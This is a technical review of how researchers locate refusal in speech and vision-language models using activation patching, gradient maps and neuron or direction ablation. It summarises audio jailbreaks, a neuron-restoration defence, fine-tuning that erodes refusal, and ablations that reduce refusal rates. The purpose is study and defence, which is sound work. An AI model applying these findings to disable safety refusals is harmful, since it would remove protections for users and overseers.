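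In two control experiments, Peng and Nuchged made the same patch at layer 1, and the shifts were practically zero. This shows that swapping two activations doesn't by itself disturb the answer. At layer 1, however, the last position has received almost no information from the audio tokens, so the patch replaces one vector with a nearly identical one. The result therefore doesn't show that the early layers ignore tone, and patching the audio tokens at layer 1 might well have had a large effect.

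For the other control, they used the late layer again but replaced the activations at every position instead of just the last. In each pair of numbers in the table, the first should be positive and the second negative.

| Model and contrast | Last position only | All positions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni, question/statement | +1.15 / −1.15 | +1.15 / −0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, happy/sad | +3.23 / −3.17 | +1.12 / −1.52 |
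| Qwen2.5-Omni, angry/neutral | +3.37 / −3.38 | +3.23 / −1.20 |
| Phi-4, question/statement | +1.69 / −1.80 | +3.19 / +1.65 |
| Phi-4, happy/sad | +1.00 / −1.08 | −0.10 / −2.89 |
| Phi-4, angry/neutral | +0.54 / −0.47 | −0.37 / −0.46 |

Replacing more of the activations made the results less consistent, and in Phi-4 some shifts went in the wrong direction. Peng and Nuchged say this is expected when a patch replaces many token states, and they take it as further evidence that the last position is the one that matters.

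That reading has a problem. If a patch replaced every position at one layer, the later layers would receive only the donor recording's activations, and the model would give the donor's answer. The two shifts would then be equal and opposite. Since they aren't, the replacement was probably incomplete or misaligned. One likely reason is that the two recordings in a pair differ in length, so their audio tokens don't line up.

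Recordings are harder to align for activation patching than text. A researcher can choose two written words with the same number of tokens, but "neighbour's" takes longer to say than "own", and in Qwen2.5-Omni a difference of 300 milliseconds shifts everything after it by seven or eight tokens. A patch at the position of "door" in one recording might land on "lock" in the other. Researchers could stretch or pad the recordings to match, but this might make them sound unnatural.

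A null result can also come from the design of an experiment. *Beyond Text Following* (2026) examines speech models that often follow written text when it contradicts the recording they receive with it. Patching the last position from a run without the conflict restored the answer supported by the audio, with an average recovery of 0.81. Patching the audio tokens restored nothing, because both runs used the same recording and the patch copied in activations that were already there. The paper therefore treats the audio-token patches as negative controls. Patching detects only differences between two runs, so this null result doesn't show that the audio tokens don't matter.

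### Restoring refusal in a disturbed model

In *SPIRIT* (2025), Djanibekov, Mukhituly and colleagues used patching to defend Qwen2-Audio against recordings altered to prevent a refusal. The clean run used the original recording, which the model does not comply with, and the corrupted run used the altered one. The researchers ranked neurons, the units in the network's feed-forward layers, by how much their activations differed on average between the two runs. They then restored the clean values in the top few percent. Other versions of the defence set those neurons to zero or added a constant to them. The researchers tried each version separately in the audio encoder and in the backbone.

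| Defence | Safe responses to altered recordings (%) | Answer quality on ordinary audio (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.5 | 6.77 |
| Restore 5% of backbone neurons | 96.3 | 6.80 |
| Restore 5% of encoder neurons | 99.3 | 6.49 |
| Zero 5% of backbone neurons | 60.2 | 6.63 |
| Zero 5% of encoder neurons | 99.6 | 6.49 |
| Remove noise from the recording | 99.2 | 6.28 |
| Add white noise, three strengths | 95.9 to 98.6 | 5.25 to 5.96 |

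The safety and quality scores for patching the backbone as a defence come from different set-ups. Patching restored most refusals when the researchers used activations from the original recording, which a real defender wouldn't have. They found no loss in answer quality, but they tested that with a version of the incoming audio cleaned by noise-removal software.

Restoring refusal by repairing a set of neurons does not show that refusal is located in them. Repairing 5 percent of the backbone's neurons restores refusal, but so does repairing 5 percent of the encoder, which was originally part of a speech recogniser. Removing noise from the audio before it enters the model works just as well.

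A three-stage example shows why all these repairs succeed. Suppose the encoder passes its output to the early backbone layers, those layers pass theirs to the late ones, and only the late layers determine whether the model refuses. Altering the recording disturbs the encoder's output, and the disturbance passes to each later stage. Restoring the output of either the encoder or the early layers gives the late layers a clean input, and restoring the late layers' own output also works. The recovery rate is therefore 1 at all three places, so the experiment shows the route the disturbance takes but not which stage determines refusal.

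*SPIRIT* selects neurons because the alteration changed them, whether or not refusal depends on them, which strengthens this interpretation. It is also not very surprising that restoring so few neurons is enough. If five neurons in a hundred change by 10 and the other 95 change by 0.5, those five account for about 95 percent of the total squared change, so restoring them removes nearly all of the disturbance.

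The white noise results are the hardest to reconcile with the idea that patching shows where refusal is located, because white noise doesn't restore anything. It adds a second disturbance to the first, yet at the two lower strengths the rate of safe responses was still about 98 percent. Jin and colleagues likewise found that random noise gave much of the protection against tampered sound. The adversarial alterations seem to be so fragile that almost any large enough change during processing breaks them.

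Restoring the backbone neurons worked better than zeroing them (96.3 against 60.2 percent), perhaps because their clean values carry something the model needs in order to refuse. If those neurons had carried only the disturbance, zeroing them should have worked about as well as restoring them. But the gap may instead come from the zeroing itself. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026), which studies models that take images, points out that zeroing a neuron gives the later layers a signal unlike any they normally receive, which can have effects unrelated to safety. That study instead replaces each neuron's activation with its average over safe requests, and compares the effect with that of 300 control neurons spread over the layers in the same proportions. *SPIRIT* has no such test, so either explanation could be right.

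The safety score is based on stock phrases such as "Sure" and "Here is the", so it can count an irrelevant or meaningless reply as safe. Adding a constant to 0.1 percent of the encoder's neurons raised the score to 99.7 percent. But the same change raised the model's word error rate on ordinary read speech from 2.6 to 85.9 percent, so the model scored as safe mainly because it could barely understand the requests. Djanibekov and colleagues acknowledge that the scores for this method are inflated. The problem is probably smaller for patching in the backbone, where the word error rate rose only to 3.2 percent.

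They also found that changing the top-ranked neurons gave a stronger defence than changing randomly chosen ones, even with fewer neurons changed. The ranking therefore isn't arbitrary, but it would beat random choice even if none of the neurons had anything special to do with refusal, because it picks the ones that the alteration changed most. A better test would be to restore the same neurons and check whether transcription of the altered recording also improves. If everything the model does with the recording recovers together, the neurons carry general information about the sound.

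Researchers would also have to test requests similar to the one they patched the model to refuse. *PatchBench* (2026) argues that overall safety scores don't measure this. A good patch should make the model refuse paraphrases of the harmful request but still answer harmless requests with similar wording. In the case of the lock question, the model should still help someone who is locked out of their own house. General answer quality, which *SPIRIT* measures, could stay high even if the patched model refused to help that person.

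In a smaller, exploratory experiment in *Prosody-driven Jailbreaks in Audio LLMs*, Qian and Li (2026) found that restoring activations at a single attention head of Qwen2-Audio reduced harmful answers, while random patches did not. They say this doesn't establish a general mechanism.

### The corrupted input and the score

Patching results depend on two choices researchers make before they start. Zhang and Nanda (2023) studied both in text models in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. The first is how to corrupt the input. For a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", researchers can add random noise to the vectors for "The Eiffel Tower" or replace the name with "The Colosseum".

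On 145 pairs of factual prompts, noise produced a clear peak around layer 16 of GPT-2 XL, an older language model, but the peak almost disappeared with replacement. Across settings, the peak was two to five times higher with noise than with replacement. In a task where GPT-2 had to work out which of two people received something, the two methods picked out different attention heads. Noise made one head that earlier work had found helpful appear harmful to the task, apparently because it disrupted the head's normal behaviour.

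Zhang and Nanda recommend replacement because it keeps the corrupted prompt within the range of inputs the model normally handles. They don't dismiss results from noise. In some arithmetic tasks, replacement gave a sharper peak than noise did.

Chen and colleagues defend silence on similar grounds, as a neutral input that leaves the structure of the prompt intact. Silence seems a reasonable choice for a question about the speaker's gender, but it would be a bad one for refusal, because Foo and Lee's zeroing experiment suggests that a model may lean towards a refusal opener even without any sound. A recording of a harmful request also differs from silence in many ways besides harm, including that someone is speaking, so a patch could move the margin just by restoring the information that there was a request.

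A better corrupted input would be a harmless request in the same voice and nearly the same words, such as the lock question with "my own" in place of "my neighbour's". At each layer, a researcher could patch the audio tokens around that phrase and, separately, the last position. Patching the audio tokens should restore the refusal in the early layers, and patching the last position should restore it in the late layers. The layer where this changes would show where the relevant information moves from the audio tokens to the last position.

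Even this experiment would not show what information reaches the last position. It might be the fact that the door belongs to a neighbour, or it might be a decision to refuse. Patching in the last position from an unrelated harmful request, such as one about fraud, could distinguish the two. If the model then declines to help with fraud, the patch carried the topic along with the refusal; if it declines to help with the lock, the patch carried something closer to the refusal alone.

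The other choice is which score to use. Chen and colleagues used the probability of the right answer, but Zhang and Nanda prefer logit differences, partly because probability can miss components that work against the right answer. To see how, suppose the refusal margin is 6 in the clean run and −3 in the corrupted run, and that we count only the refusal and compliance openers when converting margins to probabilities.

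| Effect of the patch | Recovery by margin | Recovery by probability |
|---|---|---|
| Raises the margin from −3 to 3 | 67% | 95% |
| Lowers the margin from −3 to −6 | −33% | −5% |

Both patches moved the refusal margin by at least a third of the full distance between the runs, but when measured by probability, the first looks like an almost complete repair and the second looks negligible. A probability score could therefore overlook components like the attention heads Yin and colleagues found, which push models away from refusing. The refusal margin largely avoids this problem because it is a difference of logit scores.

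### Routes that exist only in the patched run

A researcher can copy only a vector's component along one direction, rather than the whole vector, to try to transfer a single concept. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a patch can change the output as expected and still mislead researchers about where the model represents the concept.

Activation patching can change a model's output even when the patched coordinates play no part in its normal decision. Suppose the first of two coordinates differs between harmful requests (1) and harmless ones (−1), but no later layer uses it. The second strongly affects the output but is always 0 in practice. Now patch along the diagonal direction $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, from the harmful request (1, 0) into the harmless request (−1, 0). The components along the diagonal are $1/\sqrt{2}$ and $-1/\sqrt{2}$,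 so the patch adds (1, 1) to the harmless request's vector and produces (0, 1). This changes the second coordinate from 0 to 1, so the output changes as if the request were harmful. Makelov and colleagues call this a dormant parallel pathway.

Makelov and colleagues conclude that patching a direction needs further evidence to support it, not that it is useless. In a 2024 reply, Wu and colleagues objected that the definition of an illusion was too broad, since it also covers explanations most people would accept. They also argued that the illusions found in practice came from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

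The worry is more serious for some refusal directions than for others. In the example, the averages for harmful and harmless requests are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so their difference lies entirely along the first coordinate. Patching along that direction would leave the second coordinate at 0 and correctly show no effect. Foo and Lee computed their directions as a difference of means, which gives some protection against this illusion. A direction found by searching for the largest effect on the output, as Wollschläger and colleagues did with gradient descent, is more exposed, because the search can pick a direction that uses a dormant coordinate.

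### Finding a place and changing it

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether the place where patching locates a fact is also a good place to change it. They used 652 facts known to GPT-J, an open 6-billion-parameter language model. For each fact, they corrupted the subject with noise and restored the feed-forward activations in groups of five layers, to see where recovery was highest. They then edited one layer's weights to replace the fact with a false one, and repeated this for different layers.

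The patching results were almost no help in predicting where an edit would work. At layer 6, the editing method's usual target, success was slightly lower for facts with higher recovery there (a correlation of −0.13). The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variation in success, and adding the patching results raised this to 94.8 percent. One reason may be that success had little room to vary, since the edits achieved, on average, more than 96 percent of the possible change at every layer tested except the last.

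Hase and colleagues looked for a version of the editing task in which patching results would agree with editing success. Patching predicted success better when the edit imitated the patching experiment, with a noisy input and the true answer as the target, but the choice of layer was still a far better predictor. They consider patching a reasonable way to study where a model holds information, but object to assuming that the same place is the best one to intervene.

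Hase and colleagues note that many studies confirm a location by changing the model there and checking that its behaviour changes. This check doesn't show that changing the model elsewhere would have worked less well. In Qwen2-Audio, for example, Djanibekov and colleagues brought back refusal by restoring 5 percent of the neurons at either of two very different places.

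## Whether gradient peaks mark hearing the words or deciding to refuse

Activation patching can restore a refusal at places with no special role in refusing, and gradient peaks are similarly ambiguous. Suppose the gradient map for "How do I pick the lock on my neighbour's door?" peaks at "lock". The model may need to recognise that word before it can refuse, and small changes to the sound may make the word harder to recognise. On this *recognition* reading, the peak marks a step before refusal. On a *direct* reading, the parts of the model that produce refusals respond to the sound itself, such as a threatening tone. On a *general* reading, that stretch of sound affects any output, harmful or not, perhaps only because it is quiet and waveform gradients tend to be steeper in quiet sounds.

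To see how the readings differ, a researcher could cut the request into the segments "How do I", "pick the lock", "on my", "neighbour's" and "door". They could then make the refusal map, followed by maps for two written questions about the same recording, and finally change the voice or the wording.

| Test | Recognition | Direct | General |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the peaks match the harmful words? | Yes, mostly "pick the lock" and "neighbour's" | Perhaps, but they can also follow tone or background sound | Only by chance |
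| Map for "What does the speaker want to open?" | Also peaks at "pick the lock" | Lacks the refusal peaks | Has the same peaks |
| Map for "Is the speaker a man or a woman?" | Lacks the refusal peaks | Lacks the refusal peaks | Has the same peaks |
| Same words in another voice | Peaks stay on the same words | Peaks may move or disappear | Peaks follow quiet stretches and similar features |
| Same request in other words | Peaks move to the new harmful words | Peaks caused by tone stay if the tone does | Peaks follow quiet stretches and similar features |

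Peaks on harmful words count against the general reading, but they don't show whether the model recognized the words or responded directly to their sound. The question about what the speaker wants to open is more useful because its answer depends on the word "lock" but has nothing to do with refusing. A single map could also contain more than one kind of peak.

### Two causes of a peak

Suppose the model refuses purely on the basis of the words. Let $u_k$ be a score for how confidently it recognises the words in segment $k$, and suppose the refusal margin depends on the recording only through these five scores, so that $G(x) = h(u_1, \dots, u_5)$. If each score depends only on the sound in its own segment, the chain rule gives, for a reading $x_i$ in segment $k$,

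$$\frac{\partial G}{\partial x_i} = \frac{\partial h}{\partial u_k}\,\frac{\partial u_k}{\partial x_i}.$$

Squaring the slopes and adding them up over the segment gives its gradient energy:

$$E_k = w_k^2\, r_k^2.$$

Here $w_k = \partial h / \partial u_k$ measures how much the refusal depends on the words in the segment, and $r_k$, the length of the gradient of $u_k$, measures how strongly a small change in the sound can affect their recognition. The table uses invented values. Its last column is the map for plain transcription, in which every segment counts equally.

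| Segment | $w_k$ | $r_k$ | Refusal map (%) | Transcription map (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How do I | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| pick the lock | 4 | 2 | 64 | 25 |
| on my | 1 | 3 | 9 | 56 |
| neighbour's | 5 | 1 | 25 | 6 |
| door | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |

The refusal depends most on "neighbour's", but the model recognises that word so securely that it accounts for only a quarter of the refusal map. Dividing the refusal map by the transcription map removes $r_k$ and leaves numbers in the ratio 1 : 16 : 1 : 25 : 1, which are the squares of $w_k$. In a real model, the division would remove $r_k$ only approximately, because the encoder mixes adjacent sounds.

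The formula shows that the shape of an audio gradient map depends heavily on speech recognition, but the weights $w_k$ still come from the refusal. This makes a common objection only partly right, namely that the map shows only speech recognition because the model may refuse based on an internal transcript. Even if a model worked entirely from a transcript, a corrected map could show which words the refusal depends on.

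### Evidence for an internal transcript

Foo and Lee raise this possibility about their own results, because a refusal direction fitted on text worked almost as well on speech. Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, tested it on other tasks by comparing speech models with cascades, in which a speech recogniser writes a transcript and a text model answers it. Each cascade used Whisper as the recogniser and the same text model as the speech model's backbone. If a speech model works from an internal transcript, it and its matching cascade should give the same answers, including the same wrong ones.

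Ultravox agreed closely with its cascade, scoring 0.93 for sorting news stories by topic, 0.78 for common-sense questions and 0.75 for judging whether a review is positive, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When both systems got a news topic wrong, they chose the same wrong topic 96 percent of the time. Qwen2-Audio agreed less with its cascade (0.54 to 0.85), so the transcript account fits some designs better than others.

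Billa also looked for the transcript inside the models by converting the vectors at each layer into words from the model's output vocabulary. By Ultravox's final layer, 34 percent of these words and word pieces appeared in the true transcript. Given this rough text, a separate copy of the backbone agreed closely with Ultravox on news topics (0.94) but very little on reviews (0.14). A few keywords are enough to identify a topic and may be enough to refuse a blatant request, but the lock question also requires the model to keep track of whose door it is.

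The most dramatic result may not show that the model relies on an internal transcript. When Billa erased text-predicting directions from nine layers of Ultravox at once, accuracy on news topics fell from 82.9 percent to zero, while erasing equally many random directions left it at 78.9 percent. Guessing among the four topics would score about 25 percent, so a score of zero means that the model had stopped giving valid answers. The erasure stayed on while the model wrote its reply, so it may have damaged the model's ability to write rather than an internal transcript.

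*Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text* (2026) offers weaker evidence. It studied three models trained only to predict the next token, not to transcribe speech. Three decoding methods could all recover the word being spoken from the models' internal vectors, mostly from the middle layers onwards.

None of these experiments involved refusal, but they make it plausible that a spoken request reaches the part of the backbone that produces refusals as something close to text. One finding about refusal itself also supports this. Djanibekov and colleagues found that Whisper's errors on their altered recordings were mostly on sensitive words, although the speech model may make different errors.

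### When the words stay the same but the sound changes

A plain transcript leaves out tone, the speaker's age and background noise. If refusal depends only on the transcript, changing these should not affect refusal unless it makes the words harder to recognise.

*VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests speech models on requests with harmless wording that call for caution because of the voice or setting, such as a child asking how to replace a ceiling light bulb. The models often answered as usual, even though every prompt reminded them that the right response might depend on the speaker or background. When asked directly, the leading models could usually tell that the speaker was a child, and they responded appropriately when the prompt stated this in words. So they had access to the information, but it had little effect on their answers. By contrast, the models refused requests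 with harmful words about as often in speech as in text. Wang and colleagues confirmed key results with human recordings.

Studies outside safety also find that models rely more on words than on sound. *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found that six models identified emotion mainly from wording. *Do Audio LLMs HEAR Pain?* (2026) reports that models could compare a speaker's levels of pain from written descriptions of the voice but not from the voice itself.

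These results show that a voice rarely causes a refusal alone, but it might still strengthen or weaken one that the words cause. Feng and colleagues tested this by having a synthetic voice read the same 520 harmful requests in six emotions, with the speaker's identity fixed. Depending on the emotion, Qwen2.5-Omni failed to refuse between 0.13 and 0.70 percent of the requests, and MiniCPM-o-2.6 failed to refuse between 4.6 and 23.7 percent. A judge that read MiniCPM-o-2.6's replies rated between 3.1 and 8.0 percent of them as unsafe. No single emotion had the largest effect across all ten models.

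The MiniCPM result is some of the best evidence for the direct reading, but differences in word recognition could also explain it. Human annotators checked that each recording contained the right words, but the model may not have recognised them equally well in every emotion. The steady results for Qwen2.5-Omni could hide an effect of emotion, because the model's average refusal margin is so large that emotion could move it by two or three units without changing many answers. Measuring the margin for each emotion would show whether it does.

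Background sound seems to have a larger effect. Yang, Chun and colleagues (2026), in *AOR-Bench*, paired 500 harmful-sounding requests with sounds that make them innocent, much as the lock question might be if a smoke alarm were going off next door. The 12 models they tested still refused between 17.8 and 66.2 percent of the combined recordings. Yang and colleagues also report a score that combines this rate with the refusal rate for the speech alone, so one can work backwards to the speech-only rate:

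| Model | Refusals, speech alone (%) | Refusals, speech with background (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 90 | 30 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 83 | 18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 83 | 66 |
| GPT-Audio | 42 | 43 |

By this calculation, adding the background lowered the refusal rate in 11 of the 12 models. The drop was very large in Qwen2-Audio, which also matched its cascade less closely than Ultravox did. This is hard to explain if refusal depends only on a transcript of the spoken words, unless the background made the words harder to recognise.

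The models in *AOR-Bench* may have refused less often because they understood the scene, or because the extra sound disrupted them. *When Silence Matters* (2025) found that noise, everyday sounds and even silence disrupted models' answers to written reasoning questions that had nothing to do with the audio. Louder and longer sounds disrupted them more. *AOR-Bench* lacks a control with background sound that is equally loud but irrelevant to the request, such as traffic noise behind the lock question. If traffic noise lowered refusals as much as the smoke alarm did, understanding the scene would not explain the drop.

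Yang and colleagues' other comparison suggests that the models made limited use of the scene. Refusal rates fell further in every model when the prompt also described the background in words. Changing the speaker's gender, speed or emotion had inconsistent effects.

Training can change how much a speech model's response depends on the speaker's voice. *ParaBridge* (2026) describes a model that redirects a child who asks about a dangerous activity, while the version it was compared with responded only to the words and gave instructions. These are individual examples, but they show that no single interpretation of gradient peaks has to hold for every speech model. In a model trained this way, some peaks in the refusal map might well reflect the speaker's voice.

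### Judging a request and refusing it

Even with a perfect internal transcript of a request, a speech model would still have to judge the request and produce a refusal. Text models seem to represent these two steps separately. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the last token of the whole prompt. Between these two positions are a few fixed markers that end the user's turn.

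Activations at the end of the request grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful, even when the model answered it. At the end of the prompt, they grouped by whether the model refused, even when the request was harmless. *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a post on the same work, reports that removing the markers made models refuse far fewer harmful requests, and infers that refusal sometimes forms there.

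This is a problem for anyone who wants to find refusal with an audio gradient map. In a speech model, the markers come after the recording and correspond to no part of it. If refusal forms at the markers, no peak in the waveform can show its location. The map can only show which sounds affect the information that reaches the markers.

Zhao and colleagues tested whether the two signals do different things by adding either a harmfulness direction or a refusal direction to the model's activations on harmless requests. They then asked the model whether the request could cause harm, allowing only "Certainly" or "No" as answers. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". They take this to mean that the model still classified the request as harmless when the refusal direction was added.

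The "Certainly" result is more persuasive, because a direction that only triggered refusals wouldn't produce that word. "No" is harder to interpret because it can also begin a refusal, and Foo and Lee include it in their list of refusal openers. The refusal direction could therefore produce "No" whatever the model's judgement was. A reader of the post questioned whether answering "No" should count as refusing. The researchers replied that the direction may work at a shallow level, by eliciting refusal words directly.

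*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found a similar separation in a multilingual text model. The difference between harmful and harmless requests was clearest at layer 9. The change in activations that accompanied refusal was nearly perpendicular to that difference and grew from 13.7 at layer 11 to 81.7 at layer 18. *HARC* (2026) treats the separation as a weakness and trains models to link the two directions more tightly.

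### Fine-tuning that weakens refusal

If judging and refusing are separate in speech models too, it should be possible to damage one without damaging the other. Roh and colleagues argue that ordinary fine-tuning does this. They fine-tuned three speech models on harmless recordings, mainly spoken factual questions, and tested them on harmful requests read by a synthetic voice. They froze the audio encoders, so any change in behaviour had to come from the backbone.

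The table shows one fine-tuned version of each model. Harmful answers are given as a percentage of 520 requests, as judged by an automatic classifier. The "with reminder" column shows the results when the test was repeated with a written instruction to refuse harmful requests.

| Model | Harmful answers before (%) | After fine-tuning (%) | After, with reminder (%) | Reasoning score, before and after (%) |
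|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 4.62 | 65.58 | 0.00 | 63.7, 58.4 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 7.69 | 24.42 | 0.00 | 52.5, 48.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.19 | 30.09 | 0.58 | 59.5, 60.2 |

The size of the effect depended on the training recordings. The highest rate was 87.12 percent, in another version of Kimi-Audio, but some sets of recordings made that model slightly safer.

Roh and colleagues conclude that the models still detect harmful content but no longer refuse it. Their evidence that refusal was lost is stronger than their evidence that detection survived. Because the encoder was frozen, the backbone receives the same input as before, but a model may judge harm in the backbone, which did change. They didn't use a probe to check whether the fine-tuned models could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

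They also point to the small changes in reasoning scores, but only Qwen2.5-Omni's scores give much reason to think that general ability survived. The four reasoning tasks each have two possible answers, so guessing gets about 50 percent right. Audio Flamingo 3 scored close to that both before and after, and Kimi-Audio lost more than a third of its lead over guessing.

The reminder is stronger evidence. If models refuse nearly all harmful requests when reminded to, they must still be able to recognise them, unless the reminder makes them refuse almost everything. Testing the reminder on harmless requests would show whether it does.

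Roh and colleagues measured how far activations lie along a refusal direction. At layer 26 of Audio Flamingo 3, the average fell from about 186 to 34 in one version fine-tuned on recordings and to 8 in another that gave more harmful answers. When they trained the same model on transcripts of those recordings, the average stayed much higher, and one version gave fewer harmful answers than the original (2.12 percent). The average tracked harmful answers less closely in Qwen2.5-Omni. It fell from about 310 to 37 after training on audio and to 42 after training on text, yet the text version gave more harmful answers (16.35 against 9.42 percent).

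One reason for caution is that each direction was built from the requests the original model refused and the few it answered. Audio Flamingo 3 answered 40 of the 520 requests and Qwen2.5-Omni answered only one, so Qwen2.5-Omni's direction partly reflects whatever was peculiar to that request.

Roh and colleagues say that fine-tuning overwrites detection and refusal together in text models, in contrast to their result in speech models. But Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness signal in text models was largely unchanged after fine-tuning taught the models to accept harmful requests. The separation between detection and refusal may therefore not be specific to speech, and the text result indirectly supports the claim that detection survived in the speech models.

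If fine-tuning halved every $w_k$ in the earlier example without changing recognition, each segment's gradient energy would fall to a quarter of its value, but the shares would still be 1, 64, 9, 25 and 1 percent. The map would look the same even though the model had become much less sensitive to the harmful words. Researchers should therefore report the total gradient energy along with the map. Comparing the map and the total before and after fine-tuning would be a good use of Roh and colleagues' models. If the peaks stay in place as refusals disappear, they probably mark recognition.

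### What would settle it

For requests whose harm lies in their wording, the evidence favours the view that gradient peaks mark hearing the words rather than deciding to refuse. Models refuse such requests about as often in speech as in text and make little use of what a voice reveals, and at least some of them closely resemble a transcriber attached to a text model. The evidence is strongest for Ultravox and Qwen2.5-Omni. It is weaker for Qwen2-Audio and Kimi-Audio, whose refusals fell sharply when Yang and colleagues added background sound, and for MiniCPM-o-2.6, whose refusals varied with the emotion in the voice.

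All of this evidence is indirect, because none of these studies made a gradient map. They measured models' answers or the contents of their activations, whereas the clearest predictions of the general reading are about the maps. Most of the harmful requests also used synthetic speech. Natural recordings could make recognition less secure, which would raise $r_k$ and change the map even if the refusal depended on the same words.

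A direct test would need only a few gradients per recording. For the lock question, a researcher would compute one for the refusal margin, one for the answer to "What does the speaker want to open?" and one for the answer to "Is the speaker a man or a woman?" If all three gradients peak at "pick the lock", the peak is weak evidence about refusal. If only the gradient for the speaker's sex lacks the peak, word recognition is the likely cause. If only the refusal gradient has the peak, the researcher would need one more gradient, for a question that depends on "neighbour's" as well as "lock", such as "Does the speaker own the lock?" If that gradient also lacks the peak, and the refusal peak changes when a calmer voice reads the same words equally clearly, the refusal probably depends on something in the sound that a transcript would leave out.

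## What vision-language models show about where refusal sits

Whether a gradient peak matches a mechanism inside the model depends partly on how compact that mechanism is. Some of the most detailed measurements of this come from vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. They have the same general design as speech models, with an image encoder in place of the audio encoder. Harmful content can reach the language model backbone as text or as an image, so researchers can test whether one mechanism handles both.

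### Searching a million neurons

In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026), Li, Zhang and colleagues searched ten vision-language models, with 2 to 32 billion parameters, for safety neurons. These are individual neurons whose activity causes the model to refuse harmful requests. The paper counts each number in the output of an attention layer or in a feed-forward layer as a neuron. Each model has about a million neurons, too many to test one by one.

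The search therefore starts with a screen that takes little compute. Li and colleagues kept only the harmful requests that the model refused and the safe ones that it answered. For each layer and component, they trained a probe on the activations at the last input position to tell the two groups apart. They then scored each neuron by how much its average activation differed between the groups, and kept those more than three standard deviations from their layer's average. This left about 2,000 neurons per model, and the 500 with the highest scores went on to a causal test.

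In that test, they replaced one neuron's activation with its average over safe requests. They measured how far this lowered the probability that the reply would open with a refusal phrase, averaged over 250 harmful requests. Changing almost any neuron moves the output a little, so they did the same to 300 control neurons and computed

$$Z_n = \frac{\overline{\Delta P}_n - \mu_{\text{ctrl}}}{\sigma_{\text{ctrl}}},$$

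where $\overline{\Delta P}_n$ is the average drop for neuron $n$, and $\mu_{\text{ctrl}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{ctrl}}$ are the mean and standard deviation of the drops for the controls. If none of the 500 candidates mattered, about 25 would still pass an ordinary 5 percent significance test by luck. The researchers used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which aims to keep false discoveries to 5 percent of the confirmed neurons.

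A single search can miss backup neurons because of self-repair. Li and colleagues therefore held the confirmed neurons at their safe averages and repeated the whole search, for three rounds in all. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, they found 76, 22 and 7 neurons in successive rounds. Across the ten models, they found only 38 to 78 percent of the final set in the first round.

They ran the same search on 2,417 harmful and 2,417 safe images. They paired every image with the same typed request for the steps of the activity shown, so any difference in whether the model refused had to come from the image.

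### Dozens of neurons for text, very few for images

The table shows five of the ten models. It gives the change in refusal rate, in percentage points, after ablating the neurons, first on material similar to what the search used and then on material from other sources.

| Model | Text neurons | Similar requests, new requests | Image neurons | Similar images, new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 105 | −21.0, −16.5 | 1 | −40.0, 0.0 |
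| Qwen3-VL-2B | 48 | −33.0, −21.0 | 4 | −23.6, +3.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100 | −9.0, −7.5 | 9 | −33.5, +0.4 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 77 | −18.5, −11.5 | 9 | −8.5, −6.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 123 | −17.5, −2.0 | 0 | – |

Across all ten models, the search found 48 to 130 text neurons, about 0.01 percent of the total. Ablating them lowered refusal by 9 to 33 points on similar requests and by 2 to 21 points on new ones, with little change in general ability.

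The search found between 0 and 9 image neurons per model, even though the researchers searched one more type of component for images than for text. These neurons had large effects on images like those used to find them, and a single neuron in Qwen2.5-VL accounted for 40 points. On new images the effects mostly vanished, and in some models they changed sign. Li and colleagues suspect that the neurons respond to visual features common in their collection, where 82.5 percent of the harmful pictures came from one source. No neurons passed the test in Gemma, even though it refused most of the harmful pictures. None passed in GLM-4.1V either, but it refused so few pictures that there was little to find.

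The text neurons also contribute to refusing pictures. When harmful pictures were paired with the neutral request, ablating the text neurons lowered refusal by 20 points on average, while ablating the image neurons changed it by between −6.9 and +24.0 points. For harmful typed requests, the average changes were 43 points for the text neurons and about 1 point for the image neurons. But the effect of the text neurons varied widely. Qwen3.5-9B still refused 90 percent of the typed requests without them, so most of its refusals must depend on something the search didn't find.

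### Five directions or fifty

Li and colleagues also compared text and images by directions. They used a method called generalized eigenvalue decomposition to find the directions that best separate harmful from safe activations at one layer, then removed the top few and counted refusal phrases. They report that text safety concentrates in about 5 directions, while visual safety needs at least 50. These are the changes in Qwen2.5-VL's refusal rate, in points:

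| Directions removed | 1 | 5 | 10 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | −1 | −5 | −6 | −6 | −7 |
| Text, random directions | −1 | −1 | −1 | −3 | −3 |
| Images | −30 | −33 | −40 | −53 | −43 |
| Images, random directions | −5 | −11 | −13 | −25 | −16 |

The evidence for these two numbers is weaker than it seems. The effect for text levels off after five directions, but removing those five lowers refusal by only 5 points, so they can hardly contain the whole mechanism. For images, after subtracting the effect of removing random directions, refusal drops by 25 points for one direction, 22 for five and 28 for fifty. The first direction alone accounts for nearly all of the drop specific to harmful images, and removing any fifty directions would cause most of the later growth. The raw effect peaks at fifty directions, but that doesn't show that visual refusal needs fifty. The effect also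 grew between 5 and 50 directions in three other models, by as much as 35 points in Qwen3-VL-2B, but those results weren't compared with random directions.

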